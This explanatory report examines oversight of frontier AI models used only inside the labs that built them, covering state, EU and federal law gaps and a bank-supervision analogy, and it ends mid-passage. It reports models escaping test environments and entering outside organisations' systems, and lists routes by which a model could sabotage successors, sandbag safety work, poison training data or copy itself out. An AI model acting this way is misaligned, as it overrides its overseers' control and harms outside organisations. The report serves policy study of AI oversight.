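# Supervising frontier AI models that are used only inside the lab that built them

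## What is an internally deployed model, and why would outsiders supervise it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most people first use such a model after its release, when the company sells access to it or puts it into a chatbot. The company's own staff use it in their daily work for weeks or months before that, and some models are never released.

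*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". An internally deployed model does real work for the company that built it, but customers and the public have no access to it.

Internal deployment is distinct from development, testing and release. During development, engineers are still building the model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say internal deployment begins when the system starts to perform tasks and generate value inside the organisation. In testing, staff set the model problems only to learn what it can do. Release, or external deployment, makes the model available to customers or to everyone. In practice the stages overlap, since a company can keep training and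 testing a model whose early versions already write its code.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026. The dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it could damage the company's own infrastructure. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got the first early version on 24 February. On 26 March, the magazine Fortune (2026) reported the model's existence after a data leak. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and then offered it only to partner organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Staff had therefore used the model for at least six weeks before the announcement, a figure also given in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model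 Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

Six weeks is not long by industry standards. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Anthropic may never release a model it calls Model 2, which it disclosed in August 2026. Model 2 is somewhat stronger than Mythos 5, Anthropic's best released model at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff use it "heavily" and the company has no current plans to offer it outside.

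### Work inside the lab

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the system card, describes staff using Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and product safeguards. Much of this work is agentic, meaning the model carries out a long task by itself, step by step, using software tools, and some of it happens without frequent human involvement. Mythos Preview could do a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not always reliably. By August, Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

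The most important use here is building the next model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude" (quoted by Kwon and Casper), and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set a goal of having a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Stix and colleagues describe a process in which models could propose research ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments, analyse the results and merge the successful code into the company's codebase. The resulting better model would then take over the same job.

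To do that, a model needs permission to read (the company's code, research and computing clusters), to write (new code, including code that trains future models) and to execute (launching jobs or merging changes without waiting for an engineer). When Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, good practice was for a human engineer to approve AI-written code, but they expected AI to produce more code than engineers could review.

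Current models fall short of replacing the researchers. Anthropic tests them on 449 real problems from its own research and engineering, and estimates that a full substitute for its technical staff would score at least 85%. 吕 (2026) reported in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

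### Safeguards and permissions

A model used inside the lab may be the same one that customers later get and still carry different risks, because the risks depend heavily on the configuration around the model. Kwon and Casper compare internal and external deployment roughly as follows.

| | After release | Inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage limits | Fewer; researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request |
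| Permissions | Narrow, metered and logged | Can include reading company code, writing experimental code and launching training runs |
| Settings | Users work within limits that the company fixes | Some employees can rewrite the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or connect the model to other AI systems |
| Versions | Fairly stable, because customers need compatibility | Continuous changes, without natural checkpoints |
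| Users | Largely anonymous | Employees |

Stix and colleagues gave a similar account a year earlier but called it speculative because the labs had published so little. Their argument was mostly about incentives. Safeguards often reduce a model's capability, and a company worried about its reputation with customers has less reason to accept that loss when only its own staff use the model.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, asked five developers about internal deployment. One lab said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for release. OpenAI pointed to its published framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level of capability, and added that it had no such model. Nobody outside the companies could check these answers.

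For example, Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use kept those filters off on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flag also switched off logging, which is why normal monitoring missed the gap for so long. Anthropic's later review reportedly found no evidence of misuse.

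Anthropic considers internal use more dangerous than external use, at least when the cause is misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls catastrophic harm of this kind from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage".

### The harms feared, and the evidence for each

Loss of control would mean that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them. A company might unknowingly use such a model for AI research. Researchers have seen clumsy forms of scheming in controlled experiments, and there were also real incidents in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open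 AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, describes this incident and three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a security test.

These incidents happened in testing, so they fall just outside internal deployment, but they show that a model can harm people outside the lab before any customer has used it, and that a lab can be wrong about how well it has contained a model. They are weaker evidence of scheming. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads most of what went wrong at OpenAI as incidental harm. He also points out that Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that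 the search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet.

Sabotage of successor models is a narrower worry, and one specific to use inside a lab. In April Anthropic listed six routes by which a model could do it or otherwise escape oversight:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
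- planting hidden weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company
- running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company

Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, and Anthropic conceded that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the six. Its reassurance therefore rests on evidence that the model is not inclined to try them and on monitoring in case it does. Anthropic saw no sign of unexpected coherent goals in training, and rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The evidence for deliberate sabotage so far is that the model had the opportunity and that Anthropic has become less confident it would notice an attempt.

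Theft here mainly means stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Stix and colleagues name foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. In the nearest public case, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. Access to a running model gives less control than possession of its weights. But if the report is right, Anthropic failed to keep outsiders away from a model it had restricted because of what attackers might do with it.

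An insider could misuse an internal model without breaking in. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who alters a training run so that later models are secretly loyal to that employee, or who simply instructs a model to serve the employee's own interests. They give a mild example from a released product, in which someone at Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In Anthropic's filter failure, tens of thousands of people had unlogged access for months, though nobody has shown that any of them abused it.

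A hidden concentration of power is the fear with the least evidence behind it. Suppose a company could replace its hundreds of AI researchers with the equivalent of tens of millions. It could pull far ahead of its rivals, and eventually of governments, while the public went on judging AI by the older models on sale. Stix and colleagues think companies in such a race would have reason to stop releasing their best systems, because a release also helps competitors. No company has done anything on this scale. Since they wrote, however, people inside the labs have begun to discuss keeping models back for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely,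 and that there is a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal deployment only. Some insiders would stop training new ones altogether.

Holding a model back protects the public from misuse by customers. It doesn't protect against sabotage or insiders, and it makes concentration of power more likely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections. Amodei said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Delaying a release lengthens the period of internal use unless the company also restrains its own staff.

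### What outsiders can see

Releasing a model brings a good deal of unplanned oversight. The product is on the market, so everyone knows it exists. Users report faults, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about the results, and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper, who list these signals, observe that companies often fix a problem once it becomes public. Internal use produces none of these signals. A regulator cannot independently find out which systems a lab is running, what they can do, or whether staff follow the lab's safety rules.

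Outsiders do learn some things in other ways. They learned of Mythos Preview from a leak, of the mood at Anthropic and OpenAI from employees who talked to a reporter, and of Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it. Some laws now also require reports on internal use, but the requirements have gaps, which Kwon and Casper examine. Anthropic's own publications are the most informative of these sources, but it releases them when it is ready, and its August report covered events only up to 15 July. Yicai's 吕 suspects that Anthropic's candour about risk shortly before its stock market listing was also a way of telling investors how powerful its models were.

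### The case that this is ordinary research

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains and evaluates "as part of our standard R&D process" and does not intend to release. This is a reasonable argument, since technology companies routinely try out their products on their own staff. The users are known employees, and the company controls the computers and can withdraw a model as soon as something looks wrong. Model 2 is also a fairly modest step, smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

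Internal use can reveal faults that a review misses. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card's alignment chapter, the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only when staff used the model under monitoring. If the need for outside approval had delayed internal use, Anthropic might have learned of these behaviours later, perhaps from customers.

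The argument is strongest for a model that a few researchers are studying. It is weaker for one that staff use "heavily" for coding and generating data, because the company then depends on the model's output and later models inherit its errors. The Hugging Face incident is also a reason why somebody ought to check claims of a "controlled setting." Anthropic does not base its case on secrecy or containment. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," its spokesperson told Mills. That leaves open who should do the checking, and an outsider could do it without treating every experiment as a product launch.

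Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and to drug trials, which the regulator follows before any sale. Banking is a closer match in one respect, because its supervisors also oversee models. Large banks build their own risk models to estimate possible losses, and with approval they use the results to set their capital, the funding from owners that absorbs losses first. A bank keeps such a model secret and never sells it. If the model understates the risk, the bank can end up with too little capital, and its losses may fall on depositors, other banks and taxpayers who never knew the model existed. Bank supervisors, the public bodies that examine banks continuously and can require changes, have spent decades approving these models, demanding independent checks of them and placing examiners inside the banks, but they have often failed, and the failures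 are well documented.

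## Which laws reach a model that never leaves the lab?

California and New York have written rules for AI models that a company uses only internally. The European Union's AI Act may also cover such models, depending on how a court interprets a few definitions. The US federal government has a bill and some voluntary commitments. None of these requires a company to get permission before its staff start using a new model. They mostly call for documents, so their effect depends heavily on who reads those documents and whether anybody can check them.

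### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to companies based on what they train, whether or not they sell it. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties concerning internal use apply to large frontier developers.

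The best-known duty is to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the lab doesn't require a report. The remaining safeguards are a published framework, confidential summaries, incident reports and some protection for whistleblowers.

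The framework is a document explaining how the company handles catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The company must describe how it manages such risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. It must also explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Because these requirements cover only the company's methods, it can publish a complete framework without mentioning any model that its staff are using.

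A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The statute requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. It also expressly allows the office to pass incident and whistleblower reports on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but this express power does not extend to the summaries.

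Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. Under the narrow definition of such an incident, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injury is needed if a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was probably not reportable unless the models deceived OpenAI in the process, since there is no public sign of injury or of damage on the scale of a billion dollars.

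SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A company may not forbid them to tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors and officers each quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

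An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. SB 53's new chapter doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may safely talk to.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the company's duties on frameworks, summaries and incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group. Violations include withholding a summary, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk and breaking the company's own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still writes them and can make them vague enough to be hard to break.

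### New York

New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and agreed with the legislature on changes to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so as of December 2026 it doesn't bind anyone.

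The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions, including the narrow list of critical incidents. It also requires a framework and summaries of the risks of internal use, and it is stricter than California's law in several places.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, and must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The law doesn't itself require a list of the company's models, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office" that receives it, so New York could ask for such a list without passing a new law.

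A company must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It needs the office's agreement to send its summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to announce a reasonable schedule. The office may forward the summaries to other agencies. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and the AI companies will pay its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes its powers to make and enforce rules as broad. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of the law omits third-party audits and whistleblower protection. Both were removed in the negotiations and would have helped with supervising internal use. The law also covers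 only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a lab could keep a model exempt by doing all the work on it outside the state.

### The European Union

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which combines the model with the software, tools and interface that people use. The Act's duties to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which matter most for frontier developers, apply to general-purpose models.

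Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which fits internal deployment well. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not done that.

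The fullest argument that the Act nevertheless applies comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Pistillo is also a co-author of *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The argument relies on Recital 97, part of the preamble that explains the Act's articles, and goes like this:

1. To be useful inside a lab, a frontier model needs tools, permissions and computing resources, so the lab builds it into a system.
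2. When staff in the EU start using that system, the lab has put it into service for its own use.
3. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though nobody outside the company can use the model.

Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model in one's own business already counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include app stores, cloud services and a model "used for internal processes". Pistillo concedes that this reading would remove most of the difference between the two legal terms, and prefers the argument from Recital 97.

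The same recital also supports the contrary reading. It excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and when people's rights are not affected. Pistillo quotes this passage in a footnote but doesn't incorporate it into the conclusion, although it is probably the best argument a lab has. The definition of a general-purpose model also helps the lab, since it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A lab that never releases the model can argue that this pre-market period never ends.

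Whether the duties apply therefore depends on how the lab uses the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they apply to a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A model that writes most of the code behind a chatbot sold in Europe looks essential to a product, but one that only suggests experiments to a research team might not be. Pistillo's conclusion is therefore convincing for a model in heavy commercial use and much less so for one that a few researchers are trying out. A recital also cannot override the articles it explains, which is a problem for both sides. Kwon and Casper accept the argument from Recital 97, but they cite Pistillo for it, so their paper isn't independent support.

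One of the Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), covers models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads "sole" strictly and borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that improves the lab's training methods for its next product.

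Pistillo admits that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded technological development as research. A discovery about how models learn can also be in a product a year later.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. On Pistillo's reading, that exemption ends when real internal use begins. It is still unsettled which activities the exemption covers before then. The Commission had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, found no significant explanation in them.

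Whether the EU AI Act applies also depends on where the lab uses the model. If a lab in San Francisco denied its European staff access to a model, it could hardly be using it in the EU. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That would include a system whose research results were sent to a European office, but the provision refers only to systems, not models.

#### The Code of Practice and the first test

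A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet the Act's duties on systemic risk, and it comes closer to covering internal use than the Act does. Companies that sign it agree to assess risk along the "entire model lifecycle" and to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable. Their reports to the European Commission's AI Office must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

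But the Code applies only to models that the Act already covers. Kwon and Casper point out that the detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market, and conclude that for a purely internal model the AI Office would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of the Recital 97 argument, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the company owes the detailed report too. Whether the AI Office receives test results for an unreleased model or only a general policy therefore depends on the same legal question.

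The Commission may soon have to take a position on some of this. In October 2026 the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for more information about the models that had broken into other organisations' systems (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first enforcement test of the rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

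The incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, which puts them close to the exemption in Article 2(8). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. Even if the Commission won a case, that might not settle how the Act applies to a model that never leaves the lab, because both companies sell other models in Europe and the Commission could base its case on their duties for those models.

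### The federal government

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government deeper access to AI systems than any of the laws above. Kwon and Casper explain that developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The evaluations would test for scheming and loss of control.

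The bill, which is still a proposal, would bar companies that don't comply from deploying their systems, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper therefore see no way to enforce it for a system that stays inside the company. The department also can't request a model's weights unless it knows the model exists, so it has no reason to ask a company that keeps a model secret.

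A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, as described in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Because the access period is tied to a release date, it never starts for a model that has no release date. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

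The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, may matter more here. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors can examine a company's controls before a model is released, so the Accord could reach internally deployed models. That depends on the standards, and the companies have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. No statute backs the commitments if a company breaks them.

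### One model, used for a year

Suppose a San Francisco lab with offices in New York and Dublin starts using a new frontier model on 1 January 2027. The lab is large enough to meet the size thresholds in both state laws, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. For a year the model writes code for the lab's products, produces training data and runs experiments for its successor. The lab never offers the model to anyone outside. Assume the laws stay as they stood in December 2026.

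| | What the lab owes | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The public gets the framework; the Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | The office reviews incident reports; it has no duty to verify summaries |
| New York | The same, plus registration | The public gets the framework; the Department of Financial Services gets the rest | The department reviews incident reports; further checks depend on its rules |
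| EU, on Pistillo's reading | Assessment of systemic risk and a detailed Model Report | AI Office | AI Office |
| EU, on the contrary reading | Nothing for this model | Nobody | Nobody |
| Risk Evaluation Act, if passed | Code, data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, if it knows about the model |
| June 2026 framework | Nothing without a planned release | Nobody | Nobody |
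| White House Accord | Safety team, outside auditor, internal controls | Depends on the terms of the audit | Outside auditor |

Before the work begins, the lab should review its risk assessments under its own framework, since having a model write product code all year is extensive use by any sensible definition. The lab doesn't have to tell anyone outside about the review. New York already has the lab on its register and learns nothing new.

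Both states should have received a summary by the end of March. This may be the first official sign that the model exists, though perhaps not a clear one, because a company can summarise the risks from "its frontier models" together.

In May the lab lets the model launch training runs without waiting for an engineer. Under the Code of Practice, access to additional tools can be a reason to update the Model Report, if the Act covers the model. The lab's next summary to the two states mentions the change only if the lab thinks it is worth including.

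In August the model escapes from a test environment and reads another company's files. Nobody is injured, so the lab can argue that it owes neither state an incident report. The Code, however, calls for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, even for a model that never reaches the market. By the end of the year, the public has seen a general framework, perhaps revised once, but the lab need not have disclosed that the model exists.

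### Are the three gaps still there?

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in January 2026: unclear scope, assessments that fall behind a changing model, and regulators who lack information. New York has since amended its law, and the EU has begun its inquiry.

The two state laws cover more internal use than Kwon and Casper suggest. They worry that neither statute defines "extensive" internal use, and New York's amended text still doesn't. But the word appears only in the passage about reviewing a decision to use a model, so its vagueness might let a lab put off a review. The duties to manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries apply to internal use of any extent. In the EU, the gap hasn't narrowed, and the Commission's FAQ has mainly shifted the argument to what "essential" means.

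Kwon and Casper criticise both state laws for letting a company decide when it has modified a model enough to require a new disclosure. For internal models, the problem is worse than they describe. The disclosure is the transparency report, which a company owes only when it deploys a model to outsiders, so no change to an internal model, however large, triggers one. The state has to wait for the next summary, and in California the company can choose how long that wait is. The EU's Code handles this better because it calls for a new assessment when a model's tools or computing power change, but the company still judges whether the change is material.

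Missing information is the hardest gap to close, and New York has made the most progress on it. The state will know which companies to watch, and it can find out which models they run by using its power to prescribe what the disclosure statement contains. It would still receive only the company's summary of a risk assessment, without the tests behind it. A company that lies in a summary risks a penalty only if someone discovers the lie, and Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either state's law. The Department of Financial Services is used to asking for more than summaries, because it sends examiners into the banks it supervises.

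## How do bank supervisors approve risk models that only the bank can see?

A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own risk model to calculate its capital requirement. It does not need permission to build a model or to use one for decisions about loans and trades.

### Capital requirements and risk weights

A bank with more capital can survive larger losses, because capital absorbs losses first. Banks would still rather hold less, because cutting capital frees up money for profitable investments (Basel Committee, *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions*, 2005).

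The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1975, writes minimum standards for its members to put into national rules. Since 1988 its basic rule has been that a bank's capital must equal at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A risk weight is the percentage of an asset's value that counts in this calculation. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 100% needs €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% needs €4.

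The first weights were crude because nearly every loan to a private company had a weight of 100%. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a stable manufacturer as for a loan to a company close to bankruptcy. In its second accord, Basel II, the Committee wanted capital requirements to match risk much more closely. The text, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, describes the greater use of banks' own risk assessments as a "significant innovation".

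Banks had already won a similar concession for their trading. In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of losses from changes in market prices, and banks criticised it as inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. Many large banks already measured this risk daily with their own models and asked to use those instead. The Committee proposed allowing this in 1995 and made the change final in January 1996.

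The banks knew more about their risk than supervisors did, but they also had a reason to understate it. Supervisors have handled this incentive differently in trading and in lending.

### Trading: a multiplier and a count of bad days

The 1996 rules use value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a set period. If a bank calculates a ten-day VaR of €10 million at 99% confidence and its model is right, it will lose more than €10 million in only one ten-day period out of a hundred, on average.

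The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the main requirements. A bank had to calculate VaR every day, at 99% confidence and for a ten-day period, using at least one year of past prices. Its capital charge was the higher of two numbers:

- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average daily VaR over the last sixty business days

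In the example, an average VaR of €10 million leads to a charge of €30 million. Banks complained that the multiplier was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee replied that large price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past is not always a good guide to the future, and that models simplify complex products and cannot adequately capture exceptional events. VaR also generally ignores trading during the day, because banks calculate it from their end-of-day positions.

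The multiplier protects against errors that nobody has found yet, which is useful to a supervisor who knows the model less well than the bank does. But it only scales up what the model measures, so if the model leaves out a risk entirely, tripling its estimate adds nothing to cover that risk.

#### How the backtest works

The second safeguard is backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) used a one-day VaR because a trading portfolio can change a lot in ten days. Each quarter, the bank counted its exceptions, the days in the previous twelve months (about 250 trading days) on which it lost more than its VaR.

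A correct model at 99% confidence should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but luck matters. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For zero exceptions this comes to 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The probabilities for one to four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. Together these make 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years.

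If the model underestimates risk and the true exception rate is 2%, replacing 0.01 with 0.02 and 0.99 with 0.98 gives a 43.9% chance of four exceptions or fewer. Any cut-off that catches nearly all the bad models also flags many good ones, so the Committee chose three zones instead of a simple pass or fail.

| True exception rate | Green zone (0–4 exceptions) | Yellow zone (5–9) | Red zone (10 or more) |
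|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

In the green zone the multiplier stays at 3. In the yellow zone it normally rises, to 3.4 for five exceptions and up to 3.85 for nine. In the red zone it rises more or less automatically to 4, the supervisor starts an investigation, and the bank must begin improving the model immediately. The supervisor can also forbid the bank to use a badly flawed model to calculate its capital requirement.

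The first increase is roughly the right size. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model with a 2% exception rate produces a VaR about 12% too low. Correcting that requires a factor of about 1.14, which raises the multiplier from 3 to about 3.4. The later increases partly allow for results more extreme than a normal distribution predicts.

A bank in the yellow zone can try to avoid the increase, but it has to prove that its model is sound. The Committee's list of possible explanations ranges from bad luck to calculation errors, such as dividing by 250 instead of 225. A bank whose systems miscalculate can expect the increase, while one that faced a burst of unexpected market volatility may avoid it. Putting the burden of proof on the bank rather than the supervisor makes sense when the bank holds nearly all the evidence.

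Several years of results also help the supervisor judge a model. If three years are treated as independent, a model with a 2% exception rate has only about an 8% chance of ending all three in the green zone. But a correct model has a 29% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in that time, and few banks would keep a trading model unchanged for three years.

The count also doesn't reflect the size of a loss. A bank that loses ten times its VaR in one day has one exception. The Committee told supervisors to consider the size of exceptions but gave them no scale for doing so. Bad days also tend to cluster, so a model can stay in the green zone through several calm years and then fail in a crisis, when the capital is needed. And if a bank includes steady fee income in its daily results, the fees can hide trading losses. The Committee therefore urged banks to run a second test on the profit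 or loss they would have made if they had kept their end-of-day positions unchanged.

The Basel Committee now lists the 1996 document as superseded. The EU has delayed the newer market-risk standards, so the European Central Bank (ECB) had to describe its expectations under both the old and new regimes when it updated its guide in July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB revises guide to internal models* (2025).

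### Lending: the bank supplies the inputs

For loans, the Committee gave banks less freedom. Under Basel II's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank can estimate how risky each borrower is, but it has to put its estimates into a formula that the Committee wrote.

There are four inputs. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, and maturity (M) is the number of years left on the loan. All IRB banks estimate PD. Banks on the "advanced" version also estimate LGD and exposure, while the others use values that the supervisor sets.

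A bank should cover its average losses through the interest it charges and the money it sets aside for bad loans. Capital is for losses above the average. The formula estimates how much the bank would lose on a loan in a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand years, and subtracts the average loss:

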